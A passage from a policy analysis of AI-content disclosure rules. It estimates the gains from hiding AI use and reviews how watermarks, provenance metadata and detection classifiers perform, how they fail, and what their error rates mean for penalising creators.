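Better wording may make disclosure less harmful to creators, although the evidence conflicts. Schilke and Reimann found that trust still fell when people said a human had reviewed the AI's output or AI had only proofread the text. But *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) found that not every disclosure in news writing lowers readers' trust, and Le et al. (2026) found that consumers judge an AI-generated advertisement more favourably when they think it explains AI's role clearly. Creators can't add such an explanation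 to a standard platform label that says only "AI-generated".

### Deceiving people

A label could destroy the whole value of content that works only because people think it is real. A fraudster who imitates a company director's voice gains nothing from a recording that opens with an AI disclosure, so *G* is everything the fraud would bring in.

Labels in a social media feed are much less destructive. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, showed news posts to 1,354 people in the EU and the United States. When a false claim came with an AI-generated image, people were fooled 17.9% of the time without a label and 15.1% of the time with one, a drop of about a sixth. The participants knew they had to judge whether claims were true, so they were probably more suspicious than people scrolling through a feed. A label might make more difference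 to less suspicious people.

The labels also made people less willing to believe true claims illustrated with AI images. People who run honest news accounts therefore have a reason to leave the label off too.

Political messages that rely on argument may lose even less from a label. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) tested policy messages on 1,601 Americans and reported the result in their title, *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that a label reduced interest in a policy but had no significant effect on support for it. A campaigner therefore has little to gain by hiding that AI wrote an argument, unlike one who uses a fake video of an opponent.

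### How other people's labels raise the gain

Viewers may suspect that any unlabelled post is AI-generated, so leaving the label off doesn't guarantee that they will take the content for human work. Their suspicion should depend on how many other AI users comply. If nearly all AI content carries a label, a missing label becomes a sign of human work, which makes hiding AI use more valuable.

A simple calculation, which doesn't come from the studies, shows how this could work. Let *q* be the share of posts that AI made and *c* the share of AI users who label. If no human work carries the label, the chance that an unlabelled post is AI-generated is

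*q*(1 − *c*)/(1 − *qc*)

Suppose *q* is 0.5, which is plausible for some feeds. Tubefilter (2026) cites a report by the video-editing company Kapwing that more than half of the posts TikTok recommends to new accounts are low-effort AI videos. Suppose also that a post earns $100 more if viewers are sure a human made it than if they know AI did, and that its earnings fall in proportion to their suspicion that AI made it.

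If nobody labels, viewers think an unlabelled post is equally likely to be human or AI, and an AI user gains $50 by hiding. If half of AI users label, only a third of unlabelled posts are AI-generated and the gain rises to $67. At 90% compliance, the gain is $91. With the hotel's 6% chance of being caught, the minimum sanction needed to deter hiding rises from $833 to $1,111 and then to $1,515. If everyone faced the same gain and a sanction of $1,111, compliance would settle at 50%, because the gain from hiding exceeds the expected penalty only above that level.

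Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, in *Implied Authenticity Effect?* (2026), tested whether labelling some AI images makes unlabelled images seem more authentic. They showed 877 German Instagram users twelve posts, six of them with AI-generated or AI-altered images, and asked whether the events had happened. Two groups saw labels on three of the six AI images, and a third group saw no labels. Labels made the labelled images seem less authentic by about 0.27 standard deviations, or 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. Seeing labels also made unlabelled images seem more authentic, by 0.057 standard deviations.

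Most of that increase seems to have gone to real photographs. For unlabelled AI images alone, the increase was 0.011 on the same scale, which was not statistically significant. Even if the effect is real, it is about an eighth of the label's direct effect. In the calculation above, moving from no labels to labels on half the AI posts raises the gain by a third. The study was too small to be conclusive, and people who see labels every day may learn to rely on them more than people who see twelve posts.

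Höltervennhoff and colleagues found clearer signs that people rely on labels. When some posts had labels, people were more likely to believe false claims with human-made images, which were unlabelled. For one group, the researchers left some AI images unlabelled and labelled some human-made ones. That group was worse at rejecting false claims with AI images than the group that saw correct labels. This shows that missing labels help deceivers, but it doesn't show that unlabelled AI images are more convincing than they would be if no posts had labels.

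Pennycook and colleagues found in 2020 that putting fact-checking warnings on some headlines made the headlines without warnings more believable. According to Pawelczyk and colleagues, this effect was roughly a third as large as the warnings' direct effect. Labeling some AI content could therefore plausibly make unlabeled content more believable, but the evidence so far suggests that the effect is weak.

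### Estimates of the gain

Putting a dollar value on these results requires assumptions about what attention and trust are worth. AI Forensics' *Agentic AI Accounts* counted more than 4.5 billion views on about 43,000 posts from 354 TikTok accounts that publish almost only AI content, or about 105,000 views per post. If 1,000 views earn $1 and income falls in proportion to engagement, a 7% loss costs such an account about $7 per post. The high estimate for creators uses a case described by Science Says, in which the fashion magazine SheerLux announced its AI avatars and got about half its usual engagement.

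For deceptive posts, the table uses 160,000 views, the median that Rijsbosch and colleagues found for deepfakes on sensitive topics. The low estimate assumes that a label would cost the account a sixth of its income, and the middle estimate assumes that it would cost the account all of its income.

| Actor | Low | Middle | High | Measured | Assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist, per post | $0 | $1 | $10 | Nothing | All three values |
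| Creator paid by views, per post | $0 | $7 | $52 | Views; 7% lower engagement; one case of a 50% drop | $1 per 1,000 views; income follows engagement |
| Small advertiser, per campaign | $0 | $50 | $5,000 | Loss of trust, but not of sales | All three values |
| Freelance designer, per $1,000 job | $0 | $200 | $1,000 | 20% less trust | Income follows trust; the high value is a lost job |
| Crowdfunding project | $480 | $680 | $39,800 | 39.8% less money (95% confidence interval 28% to 50%); typical project of $1,700 | Disclosure caused the whole loss; the high value is for a project that would have raised $100,000 |
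| Deceiver, per post or fraud | $25 | $160 | $100,000 | Views; a sixth fewer people fooled | $1 per 1,000 views; income follows belief; size of the fraud |

At a 6% chance of detection, it would take a sanction of about $120 to deter a creator from leaving the label off, based on the middle estimate of the creator's gain. For a crowdfunding project, the middle estimate implies a sanction of more than $11,000. Deterring the $100,000 fraud would take about $1.7 million.

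## How well watermarks and provenance metadata survive

The estimates above assume a 6% chance of detection, which in turn assumes a check that catches 60% of the undisclosed AI content it examines. If the check looks for a mark, its actual catch rate depends largely on what has happened to the file since it was generated. *AI Watermarking* (Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes honest robustness, a mark's ability to survive ordinary use, from adversarial robustness, its ability to survive attempts to remove it. The best image watermarks have high honest robustness and much lower adversarial robustness.

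### Signing and checking metadata

Suppose the hotel's video generator supports C2PA. When it exports the pool clip, it writes a record, called a manifest, that names the tool and can state that an AI model made the clip. It adds a hash, a short code computed from every byte of the file, and signs the record with a private key. A checker recomputes the hash from the file it received, compares it with the one in the record, and verifies the signature with the signer's public certificate. If the hashes match and the signature is valid, nobody has changed the clip or the record since the generator signed it.

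Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* that any re-encoding, recompression or change of format breaks the match, even if the picture looks the same. Editing software that supports the standard can sign a new record, but other software may drop the old one. Even a record with a valid signature can be false or incomplete.

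*From Forensics to Ecosystems* (Susser, Thickstun and Vidan, 2026) describes AI watermarks as the functional opposite of signatures. A signature should become invalid when someone alters the document, whereas a watermark should remain detectable after considerable alteration.

### How a text watermark works

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every candidate token a probability and picks one at random. A watermarked model computes the random numbers for these picks from a secret key and the last few tokens instead of using an ordinary random number generator. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) compares this to a board game in which players take their moves from the digits of pi instead of rolling a die. The moves look just as random, but someone who knows pi can recognise the sequence afterwards.

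*TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026) explains the mathematics of Gumbel-max, the method on which Meta's text watermark builds. The key assigns each candidate token a number *R* between 0 and 1. The model then picks the token with the highest value of *R* raised to the power 1/*π*, where *π* is the probability the model gives that token. Averaged over all possible keys, each token comes up exactly as often as it would without a watermark, but the chosen tokens tend to have high values of *R*. Readers don't seem to notice text watermarks, as Google found no significant fall in user feedback when it tested its own, SynthID-Text, on about 20 million live Gemini responses (*Watermarking*, 2026).

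To test a text, the detector recomputes *R* for each token, scores the token as −ln(1 − *R*), and adds up the scores. A token with an *R* of 0.5 adds 0.7 to the total, and one with an *R* of 0.9 adds 2.3. In unmarked text the average is 1 per token, so ten tokens should score about 10.

Suppose a ten-token text scores 20. The p-value is the chance that an unmarked text of the same length would score at least that much. The score of an unmarked text with *T* tokens follows a gamma distribution with shape *T* and scale 1, so the p-value here is 0.5%. The enforcer sets the threshold by choosing a false-positive rate. For ten tokens, the threshold is 18.8 at a rate of 1% and 22.7 at 0.1%, so this text counts as marked only at the 1% rate. A 20-token text with the same average score per token has a total of 40 and a p-value of about 0.02%. That total is above 36.7, the 0.1% threshold for 20 tokens,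 so the longer text counts as marked at both rates.

Extra length helps only if the model had real choices between tokens. The chosen token scores 1.5 on average when two tokens are equally likely and 2.9 when ten are. When only one token is possible, it scores 1 on average, the same as in unmarked text. The expected score therefore reaches the 0.1% threshold after about 50 choices between two tokens, but after only six choices among ten.

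The watermark signal is weak where the model has little choice of words, as in computer code, short factual answers and text that an AI has only proofread. Anthropic's example is the title of Newton's *Principia*, where "Mathematica" is the only correct next word. Translations carry a strong signal because the model chooses every word, so even a perfect detector will flag an article that a journalist wrote alone and then had Claude translate. Anthropic acknowledges that the watermark can't distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that it heavily edited.

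Many image watermarks hide a string of bits in the pixels, which a detector reads back and compares with the expected string. *WARP* (2026) describes the usual way to set the number of matching bits required, which assumes that each bit read from an unmarked image has an even chance of matching. Nemecek and colleagues used a 256-bit watermark and required at least 192 matches. On that assumption, an unmarked image has less than a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of passing.

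### Whether the false-positive rates are right

Real content doesn't always behave like random numbers, so a detector's false positive rate can differ from the theoretical one. Sander and colleagues tested their detector on a million unmarked Wikipedia passages and found no more false positives than predicted. But *Are AI Watermarks Valid?* (2026) shows that the rate can vary widely with the kind of text. At a nominal rate of 1%, one SynthID detector wrongly flagged 34% of code samples, 20% of texts from the European Parliament and 11% of emails. A second SynthID detector stayed close to 1% on all three, so the problem seems to lie in the first detector's setup rather than in the watermark itself.

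Error rates are usually lower for images. *Latent Watermarks under Generative Editing* (2026) set thresholds for a 1% false-positive rate and tested them on 500 other images. Five of the seven methods wrongly flagged between 1.7% and 3.4%. Errors also depend on how the detector searches. In *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (2026), a detector that searched for any valid TrustMark watermark reported a match in three of eight unmarked high-dynamic-range images. When it searched for one specific message, it made no false matches.

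Platforms may have to look for many marks at once. If a platform ran a separate detector for each of the 103 providers that have signed the EU's Code, and each had an independent false-positive rate of 0.1%, it would wrongly flag almost 10% of unmarked files. Even a single detector's flags can be mostly wrong when marked content is rare. *LLM Watermarking as Big Data Provenance* (2026) considers a million documents, 0.1% of them watermarked. With 90% sensitivity and a 0.1% false-positive rate, the detector would flag 900 marked documents and 999 unmarked ones. At this scale, marks can support penalties only if false positives are much rarer than one in 1,000, which is achievable for images but harder for short texts.

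### Untouched files and ordinary handling

The most detailed test of a deployed image watermark comes from its developer, Google. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that had already marked more than ten billion images and video frames. It reports tests of SynthID-O, the version offered to partners, against 30 common alterations, including compression, noise and changes of colour and shape, using 10,000 photographs. Reuters ran a smaller test of Content Seal, the watermark in Meta's image generator. According to The Next Web's *Meta’s AI detector can’t catch its own cropped fakes*, Reuters made 40 images, cropped them to between a third and a half of their size and ran them through Meta's detector.

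*TextSeal2* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) compared several text watermarks on the same open-weight model. Sander, Chang and colleagues had earlier tested TextSeal on 6,000 answers, averaging about 150 tokens, in five languages.

| Watermark | Condition | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SynthID-O (images) | Untouched | 100% | 0.1% | Gowal and colleagues |
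| SynthID-O (images) | 30 alterations, random strength | 99.98% | 0.1% | Gowal and colleagues |
| SynthID-O (images) | 30 alterations, greatest strength | 99.72% | 0.1% | Gowal and colleagues |
| Content Seal (images) | Untouched | 100% | – | The Next Web |
| Content Seal (images) | Cropped | 45% | – | The Next Web |
| SynthID-Text (200 tokens) | Untouched | 89% | 0.1% | Sander and colleagues |
| SynthID-Text (200 tokens) | Untouched, faster generation | 50% | 0.1% | Sander and colleagues |
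| TextSeal (about 150 tokens) | Untouched | 63% | 0.1% | Sander and colleagues |

Detectors often miss the watermark even in untouched text, whereas an untouched image is almost certain to keep its watermark. The "faster generation" row refers to speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model accepts or replaces them. The replacements made up about a third of the text here, and with the older methods, these tokens lose the watermark or carry it under a different key. Meta's newer TextSeal2 avoids this problem and detected 89% of answers generated this way. Meta's researchers ran these comparisons themselves and tested SynthID-Text on an open-weight model rather than in Gemini, so the figures may not match those from Google's own detector.

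SynthID may have done so much better than Content Seal on altered images because it is a better watermark, or because the alterations were gentler, since Google chose the alterations and their maximum severity. Severity matters. Pixel Seal, another Meta watermark, survived in all 1,500 images that Nemecek and colleagues compressed, cropped by 10% or put through a simulated screenshot. Signed metadata, which a screenshot removes, does worse than any of these watermarks.

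People also mix AI text with their own. When Sander and colleagues placed a 400-token watermarked passage in a longer Wikipedia text, a test of the whole document no longer detected the watermark once the document reached about 4,000 tokens. Testing segments separately still detected it at 12,000 tokens.

These tests start with content known to carry a mark, but much online content has none. *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (2026) examined images from Twitter posts in April 2026, while OpenAI was introducing SynthID. None of the 145 AI images posted from 21 to 24 April had a detectable SynthID watermark. Of the 55 posted over the next four days, 36 (65%) had one. The detector didn't flag any human-made images. Each of the other 19 AI images may have lost its watermark or never had one.

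### Deliberate removal

In tests by researchers in Canada, an attack removed image watermarks, including Google's SynthID and Meta's Stable Signature, more than half the time, according to the University of Waterloo's *Watermarks offer no defense against deepfakes*.

Text watermarks did even worse in *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026). Of 59 texts in which the detector had found a SynthID watermark, 58 lost it after a removal attempt that preserved the meaning. Two other watermarks disappeared from every text. The test used an open-source version of SynthID that detected only 20% of marked texts before any removal attempt, so Google's own system may be harder to defeat. Anthropic expects its text watermark to survive light editing but not a complete rewrite.

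Better engineering can make watermarks harder to remove, but a mathematical result limits how much harder. *Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang et al., 2024) defines a strong watermark as one that an attacker with realistic computing power can't erase without making the content significantly worse. It proves that no watermark can be strong under two assumptions. The first is that the attacker can judge whether an altered version is still good. The second is that the attacker can make changes that often preserve quality and that, when repeated, can lead to almost any other good output. The attacker needs neither the secret key nor knowledge of how the watermark works.

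Both assumptions are plausible for essays and pictures, which people can easily judge and which have many acceptable versions. They are weaker for specialised work whose quality is hard to judge. They also fail when only a few outputs are acceptable, but then there is little room for a watermark.

The theorem doesn't show that removal is cheap or quick for any particular system. In the proof, "quality" means how well the output answers the prompt, so the attacker may end up with a good picture that differs from the original. That might not suit a fraudster who needs one exact scene. The theorem also doesn't cover the many people who never try to remove a mark. Gowal and colleagues accept that perfect security is impossible and say they focused on making the main attacks as difficult and expensive as they could.

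Many people can avoid a watermark without removing one. Willison (2024) pointed out that someone determined to cheat could choose a language model that didn't watermark its text. Large providers have since begun to add marks, but the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Watermarking* (2025) found no text watermark at DeepSeek, xAI or Zhipu AI in July 2025. Open-weight models are a more lasting problem because people can run them on their own computers and control the software that would add the mark. A rule requiring providers to mark their output can't change copies that people have already downloaded.

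### Forged and contradictory marks

A forged mark can make human work look AI-generated. Nemecek and colleagues cite practical attacks that copied watermarks from one image to another, at least for open-source tools. A rival could use a forged mark to get a photographer penalised, and a politician could use one to discredit a genuine recording. The false-positive rates in the table don't include this risk, since they come from untampered content.

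Public detectors may make watermarks easier to forge or remove, because attackers can use them to check whether an attempt has worked. Gowal and colleagues suggest limiting how many queries a user can make. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* says that the company's text detector is open only to eligible organisations, such as regulators, fact-checkers and researchers, and to some businesses. In TextSeal2, the provider publishes one key for a weaker public test and keeps a second key secret for the full test. An enforcer could use the public test to find suspicious texts, then confirm the result with the full test before imposing a penalty.

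Metadata can also contradict a watermark. Nemecek and colleagues generated 500 images with an open-weight model, watermarked them, and signed metadata that described them as edited but didn't mention AI, an omission C2PA allows. The signature and the watermark both passed their checks, although the metadata implied ordinary editing and the watermark showed that AI had made the image. A platform that reads only metadata would have missed the AI origin. Nemecek and colleagues used certificates they had made themselves, which a checker that accepts only approved signers would reject, but approved editing software could produce the same contradiction.

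Comparing the two results for each image correctly classified all 3,500 test images, including the compressed and cropped ones. But a contradiction between the results doesn't prove that someone meant to deceive, because a designer might open an AI image in an editor that records only the edit. It would be fairer to ask for an explanation than to impose an automatic penalty.

### When a missing mark means something

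OpenAI says its checker may find no mark in a file made with OpenAI's tools because the file came from an unsupported product, was made before OpenAI began marking files, or lost its mark through editing or conversion.

A missing mark suggests that media is AI-generated only if genuine media usually carries a mark. In the earlier example, 200 of 1,000 clips are AI-generated. If half of those 200 still have a readable mark and no human-made clip is signed, 900 clips have no mark, and 100 of those, or 11%, are AI-generated. If cameras have signed half of the human-made clips and those signatures survive, the share rises to 20%. If they have signed 95%, it rises to 71%. That would justify a closer look, but a platform that penalised every unmarked clip would still be wrong nearly three times in ten.

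Some Nikon, Leica and Sony cameras can already sign what they record. California's AI Transparency Act will extend this to cameras, phones and recorders first produced for sale in the state from 1 January 2028. By default, these devices will have to embed a hidden record of the manufacturer, the device and the time, where this is technically feasible and consistent with widely adopted standards. Because manufacturers rarely design a phone for one state, the rule could affect devices sold elsewhere too.

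The change will be slow because people will keep using older phones for years and can leave the record out on new ones. The record must also survive editing and uploading. If a missing signature became suspicious, people who removed theirs to protect their privacy would seem to be hiding their use of AI. Susser and colleagues think the approach needs a fairly stable and centralised environment in which the parties aren't adversaries. A newsroom that accepts pictures only from its own photographers is closer to this than a social media platform is.

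### Avoidance and deterrence

The sensitivity of a check for marks therefore depends on whether the maker tries to evade it. Suppose a check catches 98% of AI clips whose makers don't try to evade it and 10% of those whose makers do. Both figures are assumptions. The first is slightly below SynthID's results for altered images. The second is between the 2% of texts whose watermarks survived removal attempts and the survival rate of just under half that the Waterloo result implies.

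If an advertiser would gain $5,000 by hiding its use of AI on a platform that checks a tenth of unlabelled clips, a sanction of about $51,000 is enough to make it label its clip, provided it takes no precautions against detection. If precautions are free, the sanction must be $500,000.

Precautions usually take money or time, or reduce quality. In *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement* (1990), the economist Arun Malik showed that when offenders can pay to reduce their chance of being caught, a higher fine can lead them to spend more on avoidance, which is a waste for society. The best fine may then be lower than the maximum, contrary to Becker's argument for rare but severe punishment.

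With a sanction of $8,333, precautions reduce the advertiser's expected loss from $817 to $83, so it would pay up to $733 for them. With a sanction of $83,333, hiding without precautions is no longer profitable, because the expected loss exceeds the $5,000 gain. But hiding with precautions is still profitable if they cost less than $4,167. If they cost $1,000, the advertiser would respond to the higher sanction by buying them and would still not add a label.

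If *K* is the cost of precautions and *t*₀ is the sensitivity that remains after them, labelling is the better choice only if the original condition holds and

*K* + *a* × *t*₀ × *S* ≥ *G*

A watermark that is difficult to remove raises *K*. If *K* is $20, precautions aren't worthwhile for any of the 700 people in the earlier example who would gain $10 by hiding, however low *t*₀ is, but $20 hardly matters to the advertiser. *K* can be close to zero for anyone who can get equally good results from a generator that adds no watermark.

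Susser and colleagues would avoid the problem by using watermarks to measure how much AI content a platform carries, without penalising individuals. People would have little reason to evade detection, and even weak signals become informative when added up over many files. A regulator could use these measurements to see where disclosure is failing, but the measurements alone wouldn't deter anyone.

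Where penalties apply, the people with the most to gain from hiding AI use are also the most likely to pay for precautions, so average robustness overstates how well the check deters them. In the earlier example, 50 of the 1,000 AI users would gain $5,000 each. If only those 50 take precautions, the check's average sensitivity is 94% across all users, but only 20% when users are weighted by what they gain from hiding.

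## How often classifiers are wrong and what that permits

If a file has lost its mark or never had one, an enforcer usually has to rely on a classifier. In the hotel example, the check caught 60% of AI clips and wrongly flagged 1% of human-made ones. Text classifiers now do considerably better on ordinary AI writing. The best image classifiers do about as well, and video classifiers do much worse.

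### From a score to a flag

A classifier learns from training examples which features distinguish AI-made files, then uses those features to score each new file, usually between 0 and 1, though the score is not a probability. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) tested RoBERTa, an open-source text classifier, and found that at a threshold of 0.5 it flagged 95% of human-written passages as AI-generated. *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* describes the opposite problem with an image classifier, Community Forensics. AI images tended to score higher than human-made ones, but most still scored far below the standard threshold, so the classifier caught only 7.5% of them.

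Jabarian and Imas tested Originality.ai, a commercial text detector. Raising its threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 cut its false-positive rate from 0.27% to 0.11% but increased the share of text by the language model Claude Opus 4 that it missed from 30% to 42%.

Jabarian and Imas recommend fixing the highest acceptable false-positive rate in advance, which they call a policy cap. An enforcer who chooses 0.5% runs the detector on human-written text of the kind it will check and raises the threshold until the detector flags no more than 0.5% of that text. The enforcer can then compare detectors by how much AI text they miss. Unlike a score of 0.9, a cap means the same thing for every detector. In this test, only one detector, Pangram, met the 0.5% cap without missing much more AI text.

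Pangram also missed only about 1% of most models' text under a 0.01% cap on false positives. But 1,992 human passages are too few to verify a false positive rate that low, since a detector that wrongly flags one human passage in 10,000 would probably flag none of them.

### Text

Jabarian and Imas took human passages from before 2020, in genres from restaurant reviews to novels, and had four language models write a counterpart to each. They tuned the detectors' thresholds separately for each genre. The three commercial detectors, Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai, wrongly flagged at most 2.4% of human passages in any genre and missed at most 7% of any model's passages. Pangram's worst figures were 0.75% and 2%. RoBERTa wrongly flagged between 31% and 78% of human passages, depending on the genre, which rules it out for enforcement. Because they chose the thresholds on the same passages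 they used to measure the errors, an enforcer should expect somewhat higher error rates on new text.

Short posts are harder to classify. On passages of under 50 words, Pangram's false-positive rate reached 2.5% for restaurant reviews, and Originality.ai returned an error instead of a score for some passages. Paraphrasing affects some detectors much more than others. After a tool called StealthGPT rewrote the AI passages, GPTZero missed about half or more of them in most genres and Originality.ai missed up to 21%, while Pangram still caught nearly all the longer ones.

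The research institute Epoch AI tested the June 2026 versions of the same three commercial detectors on newer language models. The detectors almost always caught text produced from a simple prompt, such as a request for a short story about a lost dog. Epoch AI then gave each model five passages by one author to imitate. Pangram missed 10% of the imitations, GPTZero 11% and Originality.ai 18%, and each missed about a quarter or more of the imitations of scientific writing. Anyone can paste a few old papers into a prompt, so *K*, the cost of taking precautions, is close to zero here.

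Bloomberg's *Do AI Detectors Work?* reports that early text detectors flagged more than half of the essays by non-native English students in one test as AI-generated, and that OpenAI held back its own text detector partly out of concern for such writers. False-positive rates in the two recent tests are far lower, but both tests grouped human passages by genre, not by the writer's first language, so their averages could still hide a higher rate for non-native writers.

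Wolfrath, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature*, ran the detector Originality.ai on 7,251 articles from *JAMA Network Open*. It flagged between 0% and 2.2% of each month's articles from before generative AI was common, and most of those flags were probably wrong. It flagged only 6 of the 15 articles whose authors disclosed AI help with the writing. The other nine may have contained too little AI text to be flagged, because the detector looks for articles that are more than 10% AI-generated.

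### Images, video and audio

Images that circulate online are much harder to classify than those in older tests. For *WildAIGC-Bench*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 600 AI-generated or AI-edited images that had circulated online, many of them with claims about public events, and 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects. On average, ten specialised image detectors caught 28% of the AI images and wrongly flagged 12% of the photographs. One detector's balanced accuracy, a measure on which guessing gives 50%, fell from an average of 95% on eight older image collections to 61% on this one.

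Unfamiliar generators explain part of the drop. According to *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026), a detector trained to separate real from fake can label as real anything it doesn't recognise, including the output of new generators. Some detectors also rely on differences unrelated to whether an image is AI-generated. If the AI images in a training set have a different compression history from the photographs, a detector can score well by measuring compression, but it will fail once a platform has compressed all the images the same way. *Déjà VAE* (2026) reports that a widely used benchmark overstates how well detectors work on real-world images.

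General-purpose AI models did better than the specialised detectors. The best of them, Gemini 3.8 Flash, caught 60% of the AI images and wrongly flagged 1.6% of the photographs. Part of the advantage comes from context. Another model, Kimi K3, rejected a picture of the Hollywood sign on fire partly because the sign had survived the wildfire. Such knowledge doesn't help with images of things nobody has written about, such as an ordinary hotel pool. When Yu and colleagues cropped away the captions and other material around 126 of the images, the general-purpose models' detection rate on them fell by an average of 13 percentage points.

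Most detectors miss small edits. Yu and colleagues tested detectors on 20 edited images whose original photographs they could trace. For 17 of them, most detectors classified both versions as real. In one case, somebody had removed two parked vehicles from a photograph and submitted it as evidence that a fire hazard was gone. No detector correctly distinguished the two versions. If the hotel had filmed its real pool and used AI only to make the pool look bigger, its clip would be a small edit of this kind.

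Commercial tools differ on how much editing makes an image AI-generated. For the ratings company NewsGuard, Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez (2026), in *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users*, tested five tools on 15 real photographs from the Iran war and two edited versions of each. Individual tools flagged between 27% and 93% of the versions in which AI had only improved the lighting and blurred the background. The two tools that never flagged an untouched photograph were also the worst at detecting edits that changed a picture's meaning.

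The largest recent test for video, *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), covers 1,830 real clips of wars, disasters and similar events and 16,056 clips from nine AI generators. It measures how often a detector gives a random AI clip a higher score than a random real one, which would happen 50% of the time by guessing. For seven conventional detectors, this figure was between 68% and 99% on older collections but averaged only 44% to 57% on the new clips. AI models fine-tuned to detect fake video caught 46% of the AI clips on average, but 1.4% after the effects of sharing on social media were simulated.

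At that rate, a platform that checks a tenth of unlabelled clips would need a sanction of about $35,700 to make the hotel label its video, compared with $833 in the original example.

There is less evidence on audio. Thompson, in *These tools say they can spot AI fakes. Do they really work?*, describes more than 1,000 scans that the *New York Times* ran in early 2026 with more than a dozen detectors and chatbots. Seven of the tools could check for fake audio, and the two best identified AI voices and music even after heavy alteration. Every one of these that checked a real recording of a reporter classified it correctly. But the article gives no error rates, so its results can't support a threshold for penalties.

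| Content | Detector | AI / human items | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text from four models | Pangram, threshold 0.5 | 7,968 / 1,992 | 98% | 0% | Jabarian and Imas |
| Text, simple prompts | Originality.ai | 297 / 495 | 99.7% | 3.8% | Epoch AI |
| Text, imitated style | Originality.ai | 297 / 495 | 82% | 3.8% | Epoch AI |
| Text, imitated style | Pangram | 297 / 495 | 90% | 0% | Epoch AI |
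| GPT-Image-2 images from X | Hive | 200 / 200 | 84% | 0% | *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* |
| Circulating images | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 600 / 638 | 60% | 1.6% | Yu and colleagues |
| Circulating images | Average of ten specialised detectors | 600 / 638 | 28% | 11.6% | Yu and colleagues |
| Heavily edited news photographs | Sightengine | 15 / 15 | 33% | 0% | Blachez and colleagues |
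| Heavily edited news photographs | ScamAI | 15 / 15 | 80% | 40% | Blachez and colleagues |
| Video | Video-LLaVA-7B | – | 71% | 40% | *RobustSora* (2025) |

Hive's result probably overstates its accuracy. Its developers seem to have trained it on images from GPT-Image-2, the generator used in the test, and the human-made photographs in the test date from 2014 or earlier, before phones processed pictures as heavily as they do now.

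A detector with a measured rate of 0% can also make mistakes. With no errors on 200 photographs, the true rate could be as high as 1.8%, and with no errors on 1,992 passages, it could be nearly 0.2% (the upper ends of 95% confidence intervals).

### How many flags are right

If *r* is the share of checked posts that are AI-made, the share of flags that are right is

*r* × *t* / (*r* × *t* + (1 − *r*) × *f*)

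Suppose a platform checks one million unlabelled posts with a classifier that catches 90% of AI posts and wrongly flags 1% of human ones. If 10% of the posts are AI-made, it flags 90,000 of the 100,000 AI posts and 9,000 of the 900,000 human ones, so about 91% of its flags are right. If 1% are AI-made, it flags 9,000 AI posts and 9,900 human ones, so about 48% of its flags are right.

The better people comply with a disclosure rule, the less an enforcer can trust a classifier's flags on unlabelled posts, because fewer of those posts are AI-made and a larger share of the flags are false. If half of all posts on a platform are AI-made and 90% of those carry a label, about 9% of the unlabelled posts are AI-made. If 99% carry a label, the share falls to about 1%.

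With Gemini's error rates on circulating images, 81% of flags would be correct if 10% of posts were AI-made, and 28% if 1% were. With the average error rates of the ten specialised detectors, the figures would be 21% and 2%.

Requiring two classifiers to agree reduces false flags but misses more AI images. On 4,000 images, the most accurate of three open-source classifiers in *Abductive Corroboration* caught 79% of AI images and wrongly flagged 5.5% of human-made ones. When at least two of the three had to agree, those rates fell to 69% and 1.7%. The study didn't test whether a stricter threshold on a single classifier would have done as well. Agreement is also weaker evidence if the same blur or compression misleads both classifiers.

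### People wrongly flagged

In China, where platforms must look for unlabelled AI content, wrongful flags have become a common complaint. *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* (2026) describes users of the social networks Rednote and Weibo whose own posts, written to popular templates, were flagged as AI-generated. Digital artists have had the notice "may contain AI" put on their work so often that some livestream themselves drawing to prove that the work is theirs. A wrongful flag can harm users because Rednote restricts the distribution of unlabelled AI content and may suspend or ban repeat offenders. Yet in June 2026 the author still found many obviously AI-generated videos without labels on Rednote and WeChat.

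Rednote receives more than 9 million posts a day. If nine in ten were human-made and Rednote checked every post with a classifier that had a 1% false-positive rate, it would wrongly flag about 81,000 posts a day as AI-generated.

The risk of being wrongly flagged grows with the number of posts. An artist who uploads 100 works has a 63% chance of at least one wrongful flag if each carries an independent 1% risk. In practice, the errors probably cluster on certain artists' work. The head of ZeroGPT, a detector that NewsGuard tested, said that unusual lighting, high contrast and blur can make real pictures look synthetic. An artist whose style has such features may be flagged repeatedly, and would then be punished under a repeat-offender rule for the detector's mistakes.

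Error rates for small units of text can mislead in a similar way. According to Bloomberg, Turnitin has said that its popular AI detector wrongly flags 4% of human-written sentences. If those errors were independent, a human-written essay of 50 sentences would have an 87% chance of containing at least one flagged sentence. Bloomberg also reported on students falsely accused of cheating.

Other people can also exploit a wrongful flag. After rumours that Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, had died in a missile strike, he posted a video of himself in a café. Hive gave it a 96.9% likelihood of being AI-generated, apparently because a light edit had blurred the background. Social media users cited the result as proof that he was dead. Blachez and colleagues found that the video was authentic.

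### Matching the evidence to the consequence

How sure an enforcer needs to be depends on what it plans to do. Suppose that acting against one innocent person is as bad as letting *L* guilty ones go. Acting on flags then does more good than harm only if at least *L* of them are right for every one that is wrong, which requires

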